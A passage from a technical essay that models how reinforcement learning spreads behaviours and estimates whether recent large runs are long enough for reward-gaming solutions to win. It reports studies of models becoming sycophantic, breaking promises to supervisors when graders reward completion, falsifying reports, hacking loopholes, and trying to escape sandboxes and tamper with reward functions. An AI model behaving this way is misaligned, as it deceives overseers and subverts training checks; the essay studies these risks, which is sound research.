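Staleness can also arise without lag, because many developers generate rollouts at lower numerical precision to save time. In a run by Zhou and colleagues, this alone reduced the share from above 95% to below 70% during training.

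### Lag multiplied by learning rate

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much uncorrected staleness a run could tolerate. They trained two Llama models and refreshed the model copy that generated rollouts every 8, 16 or 32 updates. In the main experiment, runs were stable when this interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the highest stable learning rate they tested.

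This fits the formula for the effective share, since drift depends on the number and size of the updates the model has made. The share falls faster with lag when successive updates point in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that the average log ratio per token grew with the square of the distance the parameters had moved. Doubling the lag therefore quadruples σ² if the updates point in the same direction, but only doubles it if their directions are random.

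### What clipping and token-level weights give up

Most systems limit large weights. Huang and colleagues, for example, cap them at 8. If σ = 2, this cap raises the effective share from 2% to 17%, but it also reduces the contribution of answers with weights above 8 from 48% of the weighted total to 24%. The model has recently become much more likely to give these answers, so the cap gives too little weight to evidence about newly acquired behaviour. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for the bias that clipping leaves. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that omitting the weights removes the variance they cause but corrects none of the bias.

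Another way to reduce the noise is to weight each token by its own ratio. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that when one reward covers the whole answer, the correct weight is the ratio for the whole answer. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies token weights as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product of the ratios with 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the exact weight of a ten-token answer is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.10. For 1,000 tokens, the exact weight is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

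*VESPO* (2026) explains that the approximation ignores interactions between tokens. A token late in an answer keeps a weight near 1 even if the current model would almost never have begun the answer that way. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, but for a 4,000-token answer it takes the 4,000th root of that ratio. This is the same as setting α to 1/4,000, which is almost no correction.

These compromises can work well. When Li and colleagues generated rollouts at low precision, the discrepancies added up to 8.9 nats over a long answer, far too much for whole-answer weights to be useful. A token-level correction still matched the 46.5% accuracy of on-policy training. But when the rollouts came from a copy of the model that was never refreshed, the best correction reached only 32.0%, and without correction, accuracy fell from 8.2% to 0.2%.

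### Dependence between successive batches

Even without staleness, successive batches are not independent, because earlier rollouts shape the model that generates later ones. But whatever the training history up to a given step, the next batch is a fresh sample from a model fixed by that history, so its update equals the expected update plus an error that averages zero. The running total of these errors is called a martingale.

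The errors from an earlier and a later step, e₁ and e₂, are uncorrelated. Given the history before the later step, e₁ is a known number and e₂ still averages zero, so the average of e₁ × e₂ is zero. The cross terms in the variance of the total error therefore vanish, and the noise grows like √n, as it does with independent data. Dependence between successive batches needs no design effect of its own, although correlation among answers to one prompt still does.

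This argument partly relaxes the independence assumption of Elliott and colleagues. Their weighted estimate of a fixed policy's regret remains correct on average even when earlier data influenced later policies. But their proof also uses a central limit theorem for independent observations. The similar theorem for martingales requires the accumulated variance, suitably scaled, to converge.

The expected updates, however, still depend on the path that training takes. This dependence can be large, as in an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, where a player returns each drawn ball with another of the same colour. The expected change in the share of red is zero at every draw, so the share is a martingale, but its limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After a million draws, one urn may be 90% red and another 20%, mostly because of the first few draws.

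Reinforcement learning can behave similarly, because it can reward a behaviour only after the model tries it. Five million episodes from one run may give a very precise estimate of the rewards along that run's path, but the run is still only one observation of which path training tends to take. Estimating how often training ends in solution B requires repeated runs.

Martingale arguments also do not remove the bias from staleness. Song and colleagues split each update into its on-policy value, a staleness bias and an error of the kind described above. The errors partly cancel across updates, but a bias in a constant direction adds up. If the error in each update is 100 times as large as the bias, the accumulated bias becomes as large as the accumulated error after 10,000 updates, about the length of R1-Zero's run. A biased update can also increase later bias by moving the model further from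 the copy that generated the rollouts.

### Using each rollout once

On-policy training typically discards each rollout after one update, whereas a posterior retains information from all past data. Keeping every rollout would add little, because old rollouts carry little information about a model that has since changed. Ma and colleagues assume that the KL divergence between the old and current models grows in proportion to the number of updates, so a batch's effective size shrinks by a constant factor with each update. If it shrank by 10% per update, all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would together be equivalent to about 5,000 fresh ones for evaluating the final model.

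Recent rollouts can be worth keeping. Ma and colleagues replayed old rollouts but chose them less often as they aged. This improved results over on-policy training by 46% on a search task and 133% on a visual navigation task. Replay without this adjustment consistently made results worse. Mao and colleagues, who replay only recent groups, prove that the distance between two versions of a model grows at most in proportion to the number of updates between them. If each update can change a token's probability by up to 20%, their bound reaches the largest possible distance after ten updates, so it guarantees little for older data.

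A posterior and one-pass training also respond differently to rare behaviour. Suppose a model chooses between solutions A and B, picks B with probability p, and gets δ more reward for B than for A. Each episode shifts a posterior's log odds towards B by δ on average, whatever p is, although the weights make this shift very noisy when B is rare. With plain policy-gradient training on raw rewards, the average shift is the learning rate times p(1 − p)δ, because the model learns about B only when it tries B. If B rises from 0.1% to 50%, the first part of that rise, up to 1%, takes a third of the episodes with the posterior and nearly 90% with policy-gradient training.

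## Behaviours tracked through reinforcement learning runs

Experimenters can measure how fast a behaviour spreads during training without choosing n. They usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run and count how often each one shows the behaviour. Biologists have equations for this kind of change, because natural selection also makes traits more or less common according to how well their carriers do.

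### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the answers a model could give as a population. Each answer has a score s for some trait, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. A training step multiplies the answer's probability by a factor w, the same ratio of new to old probability that serves as an importance weight for stale rollouts. The average of w over the old model's answers is 1, so the step changes the trait's average score by

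average of (w × s) − average of s = covariance of w and s

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The full version has a second term for changes in the score of the same answer. That term is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering when a later checkpoint produces it.

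Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and a step multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.02 on average and the probability of other answers by 0.995. The share of flattering answers rises to 20.4%. For a yes-or-no trait with frequency p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two growth factors. Here the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.004.

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even if the reward ignores it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations many had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking".

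### Traits that the reward ignores

To isolate the effect, Soubki and colleagues first simulated a policy that stores a probability for each of 16 actions on each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

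They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for answering correctly. The runs differed in how often the suggestion was right. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question, for a total of 12,800 rollouts. They measured sycophancy by how much changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer.

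When training suggestions were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the final effect was near zero. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so following a suggestion that is right half the time earns 0.25 more reward on average. The models learned to exploit that gap within 12,800 rollouts. The behaviour was also easy to start learning, because a model that is guessing already picks the suggested option about a quarter of the time. The experiment had no setting between 25% and 50%, such as 26% or 30%, so it doesn't show how long models take to learn from a smaller advantage.

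In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside a two-billion-parameter model while it trained for 20 steps on school mathematics. They chose 15 features from 32,768, including some whose activity initially correlated positively with reward, some negatively and some not at all. Training changed only the layers above the one they measured, so the features kept the same meaning throughout. Positively correlated features generally became more active and negatively correlated ones less active, but both levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. The initial correlation predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

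The Price equation fitted the measurements closely. In the arithmetic runs, its estimate of the total change in sycophancy was within 0.033 of the measured change. For the internal features, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. These fits are weak evidence about how training works, because the equation is true by definition. Its two sides must agree if the old and new models' probabilities are accurate and the samples are large enough. Calculating w also requires the new checkpoint. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, and say that a forecast would need further assumptions about how w and the trait evolve.

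One suggested way to counter an unwanted trait is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that show it. If answers gain probability in proportion to their reward, a penalty slightly larger than the trait's average advantage is enough to reverse its spread. For a trait that raises reward by an average of 0.01 per episode, the penalty needs to be just over 0.01, or just over 0.02 if the developer detects only half of the cases.

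Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause of a misaligned trait.

A trait's advantage can change as the model improves. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which successful solutions lost reward for exceeding a token budget. Early in the run, successive checkpoints solved the same tasks on a programming benchmark with fewer tokens. As the model became more capable, extra tokens at the higher effort settings began to improve results. Long answers probably had a disadvantage early in the run and an advantage on some tasks later, so a forecast from the early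 checkpoints would have been wrong.

### From the replicator equation to a forecast

A forecast needs a rule for how much probability each behaviour gains. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, is the simplest:

rate of change of p = p × (the behaviour's average reward − the overall average reward)

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that in a population of competing programs, any program already present gains share whenever its payoff exceeds the mean. A behaviour that is not already present does not appear.

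If a model chooses between behaviours A and B, and B earns δ more reward, the average reward is A's reward plus pδ, where p is B's frequency. B is therefore above average by (1 − p)δ, and p grows at the rate p(1 − p)δ. Plotted over time, p follows an S-shaped curve, while the log odds of B follow a straight line with slope δ. A behaviour with a frequency of 0.1% has log odds of −6.9, so it reaches a frequency of one half after 6.9 units of time if δ is 1, and after 690 if δ is 0.01.

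Some learning rules do follow this curve. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin about Cross learning, a rule that directly raises the probability of a rewarded action. As its steps become very small, Cross learning follows the replicator equation over any fixed period.

Under plain policy gradient, rarity slows growth twice. At low frequencies, a given change in log odds adds very little probability. If one adjustable number (a logit) sets the log odds of B, they also rise only at the rate p(1 − p)δ, because the model seldom tries B. The time to reach one half, for δ = 1, is then

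2 log((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p)

where p is the starting frequency. At 0.1%, the first term is 13.8, the second is 999 and the third is negligible, so the total is about 1,013.

| Starting frequency | Time to one half, constant growth in log odds | Time to one half, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 1 million |

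Making the behaviour ten times rarer adds about 2.3 units under constant growth. Under plain policy gradient it multiplies the wait by nearly ten. (Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of a large group gives about 63 units from 0.1%, if the behaviour alone decides whether an attempt succeeds.)

### Learning rate times steps

One unit of time in these formulas is a learning rate η times a number of steps S. Under constant growth, and with δ as the difference between the two behaviours' average advantages,

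log odds at the end = log odds at the start + η × S × δ

In Bayesian updating the shift is nδ, so η × S replaces n here, and the starting frequency again plays the role of complexity. Redwood Research makes a similar comparison in its behavioral selection model, which predicts an AI's motivations from how strongly training selects for each one and how likely each one was before training.

The formula does not include the number of episodes per step. Larger batches make each step less noisy but not longer, which fits the gridworld experiment, where multiplying batch size by the number of steps gave a misleading n.

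In this formula, η measures how far one step moves a behaviour's log odds per point of advantage. It depends on the network and the optimiser and is not the learning rate a developer sets, so the developer would have to estimate it by tracking a behaviour with a known advantage. Suppose such a behaviour has an advantage of 0.1 and rises from 40% to 50% in 100 steps. Under constant growth, η is 0.041, and a second behaviour that starts at 0.1% with an advantage of 0.01 would need about 17,000 steps to reach 50%. Under plain policy gradient, the same measurement gives an η of 0.164, and the second behaviour would need about 616,000 steps. Both are longer than R1-Zero's run, which had 10,400 steps.

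The two laws fit the first behaviour equally well but differ by a factor of 36 for the second. Telling them apart requires tracking a behaviour while it is still rare. The internal features in Soubki and colleagues' study were all active in at least 10% of samples, so they can't distinguish the two laws. The researchers cite work by Raab and colleagues that connects the replicator equation to natural-gradient learning, which rescales each update according to its effect on the model's probabilities. Training that approximates this rescaling should come closer to constant growth.

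### Behaviours that start out rare

Both laws describe average growth and assume that the model tries the behaviour often enough for the average to be meaningful. At a frequency of one in a million, the behaviour would appear only about five times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes. The number of episodes therefore still affects whether the model discovers the behaviour, even though it does not appear in the growth formula.

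*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a model that had to decide when to give up on a failed tool and switch to another. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a corpus of such decisions. When the corpus contained the switch in one of 23 decisions, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. When the switch was rare, training instead strengthened the model's existing habit and left it worse off than no training. Which runs learned to switch seemed to be a matter of chance.

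The model was learning a general skill, switching after the default fails, so a success on any of the run's problems counted. If one in 23 attempts includes a switch, a group of eight attempts has about a 30% chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% of attempts do, the chance falls to 0.8%, and the attempt that switches must also succeed. When switches are this rare, a single early success can decide whether the behaviour spreads in that run.

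Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls a related effect "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Suppose behaviour B starts at 1% with an advantage of 0.1 over the model's default, and behaviour C starts at 0.1% with an advantage of 0.5. Under plain policy gradient, the log odds of B at first grow twice as fast as those of C, because B is ten times as common and C's advantage is only five times larger. If log odds instead grew at a constant rate equal to the advantage, those of C would grow five times as fast and C would overtake B after 5.8 units of time. For a behaviour with a small advantage, the starting model may therefore matter more than the length of the run.

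### Strategies that transfer between environments

So far the model has faced one kind of task, but developers train on many kinds, called environments, and practice in one can change behaviour in another. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how this affects reward-seeking, which in that essay means habitually reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on that reasoning. Reward-seeking in this sense is close to training gaming.

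In each environment, the toy model tracks how often the learner seeks reward, how well it performs when it does, and how well it performs using local habits, such as a trick that works only there. Each skill improves with practice and can reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more successful and the local habit doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also take over from an equal start if it improves much faster. If the local habit becomes perfect first, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops becoming more frequent.

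Updates in one environment also have a smaller effect on the others, and reward-seeking may transfer better than skills specific to one environment. With enough environments, reward-seeking can dominate even from a low starting probability. The number of environments needed for this, plotted against the starting probability on log-log axes, falls on a nearly straight line. For example, if a tenfold drop in starting probability called for twice as many environments, a hundredfold drop would call for four times as many. Simulations with varied environments gave the same result, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the environment-specific skills.

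Suppose a run splits 10,000 steps equally among 100 environments, and a step in one environment moves a transferable strategy's log odds half as far in each of the others. In any one environment, a habit specific to that environment gets 100 steps of training. The transferable strategy gets those 100 steps plus the equivalent of half the other 9,900, or 5,050 in total. With the same η and the same advantage, its log odds move about 50 times as far as the habit's.

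The same run therefore has a different effective length for each behaviour, much as one data set can have a different effective sample size for each parameter. If the 10,000 steps were spread over 1,000 environments, the local habit's share would drop to ten steps, while the transferable strategy's would still be about 5,005.

Differences between environments weaken local habits, and the number of environments can overstate those differences. If the 100 environments were near copies, a local habit would transfer between them as well as a general strategy does, and would be trained on almost all of the 10,000 steps.

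*Physics of RL* says its assumptions may be unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task through local habits does not improve the reward-seeking version of the same skill, and that every rollout is either wholly reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all. One reader objected that the model ignores the capacity that skills take up, and that if reward-seeking works only on top of local skill in each environment, a learner with limited capacity would do better to keep improving the local skill. The simulations also run until they settle, so they show which strategy wins but not how many steps it takes. The essay proposes testing its quantities in small language models, where an experimenter can set the starting frequency and measure the transfer.

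### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary training can't reveal this dependence on tasks where the grader rewards what the developers intended.

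The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

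| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a second honesty test, on falsifying reports to regulators. Fourteen coding tests used neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership rose during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The training therefore seems to have increased sensitivity to the grader in particular.

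The difference in log odds grew by 3.5, about half of the 6.9 needed to take a behaviour from 0.1% to 50%. But this number measures how strongly a belief about the grader affects the model, not how often the model acts on that belief. To turn it into a rate, one would need to know both how many steps separated the checkpoints and how much reward the model gained by attending to its grader. That gain is zero on every task where the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, so the average gain over the whole run may have been small.

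The o3 checkpoints also don't show growth from a rare start. Højmark and colleagues examined two checkpoints and found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to elicit it. By the early checkpoint, the behaviour had already passed the stage where the two growth laws differ most.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have given reward-seeking no advantage, but the result could look the same if the run was short or the behaviour was rare at the start. If η × S × δ were 3 over a whole run, then under constant growth a behaviour that started at 10% would end at 69%, and one that started at 0.1% would end at only 2%. Under plain policy gradient, the first would end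 at 13% and the second would still be at 0.1%. A null result can therefore rule out an advantage of a given size only if one knows the starting frequency and the growth law.

Another behaviour did spread during Olmo's reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often the model remarks that someone may be testing it. The rate was about 1% in pretraining. Supervised training on examples raised it greatly, DPO brought it down to nearly zero, and reinforcement learning raised it again. The rate roughly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

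If that doubling had been from 2% to 4%, a behaviour starting at 0.1% with the same advantage would take about 29 weeks of such training to reach 50% under constant growth, and about 115 weeks under plain policy gradient. With a tenth of the advantage, it would take ten times as long in either case.

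## The largest documented runs of 2025 and 2026 against the threshold

R1-Zero's run had 5.3 million episodes. In 2026, Reflection trained its model Beam with more than 80 million, spread over twelve reinforcement learning jobs. Trial runs and a final distillation stage brought the total above 100 million. The company collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million, so the average task had about 80 attempts. The system discarded rollouts that ran past a deadline, and whole groups if too few of their rollouts finished, so not all of these attempts contributed to training. Reflection trained two expert models with reinforcement learning, then trained a third, the released model, to match their token probabilities without using rewards.

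*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a run with fewer but much longer episodes than R1-Zero's. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 episodes, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per episode. The 30 steps in the report's timeline total about 753,000 episodes, a seventh of R1-Zero's total, and 81 to 111 billion tokens, roughly three to five times R1-Zero's. Xiaomi filtered out groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, so the count excludes most episodes that provided no training signal.

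*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates a computer. Each of its 1,000 updates used 128 tasks with 16 valid rollouts per task, for up to 2.05 million episodes in total.

| Run | Episodes | Different tasks | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 5.3 million | about 208,000 | 14.8 trillion |
| MiMo (30 steps) | 753,000 | at most 47,000 | 30 trillion (larger model) |
| Qwen-CUA | up to 2.05 million | at most 128,000 | – |
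| Beam | over 80 million | nearly 1 million | 23.8 trillion |

For MiMo and Qwen-CUA, the third column gives the number of prompt draws. The number of different tasks is lower if any prompts repeated.

The share of computation that goes to reinforcement learning varies even more than these counts. R1-Zero's run used about 4% as many GPU-hours as the pretraining of its base model. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. If each GPU sustained 10^15 operations per second, that is about 930,000 GPU-hours. Four weeks of post-training on 10,500 GPUs is about 7 million GPU-hours, which suggests that Beam's post-training took roughly several times as much GPU time as its pretraining.

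Spending is a poor guide to n. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model, with 43.8% going to rollouts, 43.5% to updating the model and 12.7% to grading. If the 30 steps account for the whole budget, each episode cost about $3.50. A developer with shorter tasks could run far more episodes for the same money.

### What the leading laboratories do not publish

The leading closed laboratories publish no comparable counts for their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

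A few indirect figures suggest that the runs are large. When Anthropic searched its records for models that had gained unintended internet access, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. These included reinforcement learning episodes, evaluations and subagent logs, so the figure is not a count of training episodes. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes the labs' plan as training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments.

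Developers have a reason to add tasks as well as attempts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to more numerous, more varied and more checkable tasks and environments, with no new training algorithm. If other developers work the same way, the number of different tasks is also growing, and so is the number of tasks on which an intended solution and a training-gaming one could earn different rewards.

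### How large the reward gap could be

The average reward gap δ is the share of episodes with an exploitable task, f, multiplied by the extra reward that gaming earns on those tasks. If gaming always works and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, the extra reward is 1 − s, and

δ = f × (1 − s)

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best public evidence on f. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

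This figure doesn't give f directly. f could be lower, because some of the flagged environments may have been broken without being exploitable, and an exploitable environment can contain many sound tasks. Anthropic also says that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and that some flawed environments went undetected, which would make f higher. If 5% of episodes had exploitable tasks and honest attempts succeeded on them 80% of the time, δ would be 0.01. If 10% did and the success rate was 50%, δ would be 0.05. The extra reward is largest on tasks that are impossible without cheating, where s is zero. Anthropic says that these tasks, and tasks that allow cheating, cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour.

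Developers reduce f by attacking their own tasks before training. Reflection and Xiaomi each used an agent that tried to earn the reward without doing the work. Reflection removed every terminal task that its agent exploited. Xiaomi repaired its coding environments and repeated the attack until its agent found no more exploits. Any exploits that the agents missed remain in the training tasks.

Both companies also use a judge model during training and give no reward for success to rollouts that it identifies as cheating. If the judge catches a share d of exploits, gaming earns 1 − d on average, and the gap becomes

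δ = f × (1 − d − s)

Suppose 1% of tasks are exploitable and honest attempts at them succeed 5% of the time. A judge that catches 90% of exploits reduces the gap from 0.0095 to 0.0005. At a complexity difference of 100, this raises the critical sample size from about 123,000 to about 3 million. On tasks where honest attempts succeed more than 10% of the time, gaming would no longer earn more reward than honest attempts. However, the detection rate d is an average over the exploits that models have tried so far. A model that can predict which exploits the judge misses would use those, and d for them is close to zero.

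In Xiaomi's final runs, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories. This percentage measures how often the model was caught cheating, so it leaves out hacks that the grader missed. It does not measure the reward gap, which is how much more the model would have earned by cheating whenever possible.

Two experiments cover the upper end of the range, where exploits are plentiful. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The training had a large effect, but it concentrated flaws that would normally be spread among many sound environments, so it does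 not show what a gap of 0.001 would do.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It records the step at which half of the rollouts first exploited the loophole. The runs averaged about 230 steps and 59,000 rollouts, so a hack that works reliably can become dominant in about a hundredth of the episodes in R1-Zero's run.

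### Plausible complexity differences

Nobody has published an estimate of the difference in λ between an aligned language model and a training-gaming one. Lau and colleagues applied their estimator to transformer language models and image classifiers, but a λ for one model on ordinary text is not enough. Measuring the difference would require estimating λ for two solutions to the same tasks under the same rewards. Anthropic's deliberately misaligned model and a copy trained on repaired versions of the 80 environments would be a natural pair to compare.

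The closest measurements come from the gridworld agent, where λ rose by 98 at the first change of policy and by 203 at the second. That network had only about 197,000 parameters, so the difference in λ between a language model's solutions might be much larger. It might also be much smaller, because a pretrained model already contains most of what either solution needs. Training 13 parameters improved a seven-billion-parameter model's arithmetic, and λ cannot exceed 6.5 when only those parameters vary. Differences of 10, 100 and 1,000 cover these possibilities, but no evidence rules out smaller or larger ones.

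### Which runs pass the threshold

The next table is calculated from the free energy formula and the counts above, not measured from any of the runs. The calculation uses one point of reward as one nat. For each combination of gap and complexity difference, the table lists the critical sample size n* and the runs that exceed it.

The last column assumes that gaming earns 1 more on a share δ of the tasks and nothing extra on the rest. Only the tasks where gaming earns more, the distinguishing tasks, count, and each counts once with a gap of 1. The switch then requires 36 distinguishing tasks at a complexity difference of 10, about 650 at 100 and about 9,100 at 1,000. At an average gap of 0.01 across all tasks, R1-Zero's run would have had about 2,080 distinguishing tasks and Beam's nearly 10,000.

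| Gap δ | Complexity difference | n* | Runs past it, by episodes | By different tasks | By distinguishing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 650 | all four | all four | all four |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9,100 | all four | all four | all four |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 117,000 | all four | all but MiMo | all but MiMo |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9,100 | all four | all four | all four |
| 0.01 | 100 | 117,000 | all four | all but MiMo | all but MiMo |
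| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.4 million | all but MiMo | none | Beam |
| 0.001 | 10 | 117,000 | all four | all but MiMo | all four |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.4 million | all but MiMo | none | Beam |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 16.6 million | Beam | none | none |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1.4 million | all but MiMo | none | Beam |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 16.6 million | Beam | none | none |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 191 million | none | none | none |

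Beam's run is long enough in eleven of the twelve rows if we count episodes, and in six if we count different tasks instead. The last two columns disagree only in close cases, because leaving out the tasks on which the solutions tie changes only the logarithmic term.

An advantage must also pass the noise threshold. If differences in reward are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, all four runs exceed the 250,000 episodes needed at a gap of 0.001, but only Beam's exceeds the 25 million needed at 0.0001. At that gap, R1-Zero and Qwen-CUA would pass the complexity threshold in the tenth row but not the noise threshold. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, more episodes are needed. MiMo's run would then be too short at a gap of 0.001, Qwen-CUA's would narrowly miss, and even Beam's would be far too short at 0.0001. An all-or-nothing advantage on rare tasks needs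 only about 1/δ different tasks, or 10,000 at a gap of 0.0001, so all four runs pass if MiMo and Qwen-CUA rarely repeated a prompt.

If training were slower than the formula predicts by the same factor as the gridworld agent's first switch, about 1,500, Beam's 80 million episodes would be equivalent to about 53,000. That would be enough for only three of the table's twelve rows, and R1-Zero's episodes would be enough for one.

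But that slowdown is not a general constant. In the arithmetic experiment of Soubki and colleagues, models learned to follow suggestions worth 0.25 in reward within 12,800 rollouts. With a complexity difference of 10 and a slowdown of 1,500, they would have needed about 320,000 rollouts. Either the slowdown was much smaller, or following a suggestion needed almost no extra complexity because the models had already learned to read and copy text in pretraining.

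### Pretraining as a prior

These thresholds leave out the prior, which Elliott and colleagues include in the lower-order terms of the free energy. In post-training, the pretrained model acts as the prior, and it may already strongly favour one solution.

The simplest correction adds the starting odds. If the prior favours A over B by C nats, the switch comes when

nδ = δλ log n + C

If a training-gaming solution starts with a weight of one in a million, C is 13.8. With a gap of 0.01 and a complexity difference of 10, this moves the switch from about 9,100 episodes to 10,700. If B needs no extra complexity, only C delays the switch, which comes at 13.8/δ episodes, or 1,380 for a gap of 0.01 and 138,000 for a gap of 0.0001. C therefore matters most for behaviours that the pretrained model can already produce but rarely does. Under plain policy-gradient training, rarity delays such behaviours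 much longer than this.

Pretraining also affects how much complexity post-training has to pay for. To see how, imagine a learner that does Bayesian updating through both stages, with N pretraining tokens and n episodes. Take a single parameter w. Let the pretraining loss be ½w² per token, so that pretraining favours w = 0, and the post-training regret ½(w − 1)² per episode, so that post-training favours w = 1. The total is

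N × ½w² + n × ½(w − 1)²

This sum is lowest at w = n/(N + n), where its curvature is N + n. This gives a complexity term of ½ log(N + n). With R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, the minimum is at w = 0.00000036, so post-training barely moves the parameter. Post-training also adds almost nothing to the complexity term, because pretraining has already fixed the parameter far more precisely than the episodes could. If the pretraining loss did not depend on w, the minimum would be at w = 1 and the complexity term would be ½ log n, or 7.7.

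For whole solutions, the extra complexity of B splits in the same way. Let δλ₁ be the part that pretraining text fixes and δλ₂ the part that only post-training fixes. Let ε be the amount by which B's loss per token on pretraining text exceeds A's. Then

F(A) − F(B) ≈ nδ − Nε − δλ₁ log N − δλ₂ log n

Suppose solution B needs an extra 100 in λ when training starts from scratch, and 90 of that is knowledge about graders and how they make mistakes. A pretrained model may already have this knowledge, whichever solution it later adopts, because pretraining text contains many discussions of tests, examiners and cheating. In that case the 90 appears in both solutions and cancels, so only 10 counts against B. With a gap of 0.01, the switch then comes at about 9,100 episodes instead of 117,000.

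If the 90 is instead present only in B, in parameters that pretraining text would fix, then δλ₁ is 90, log N is about 30, and the switch comes at about 286,000 episodes, even if both solutions predict pretraining text equally well. The threshold therefore differs 31-fold depending on whether the intended solution already contains a model of the grader.

### Whether pretraining tokens belong in n

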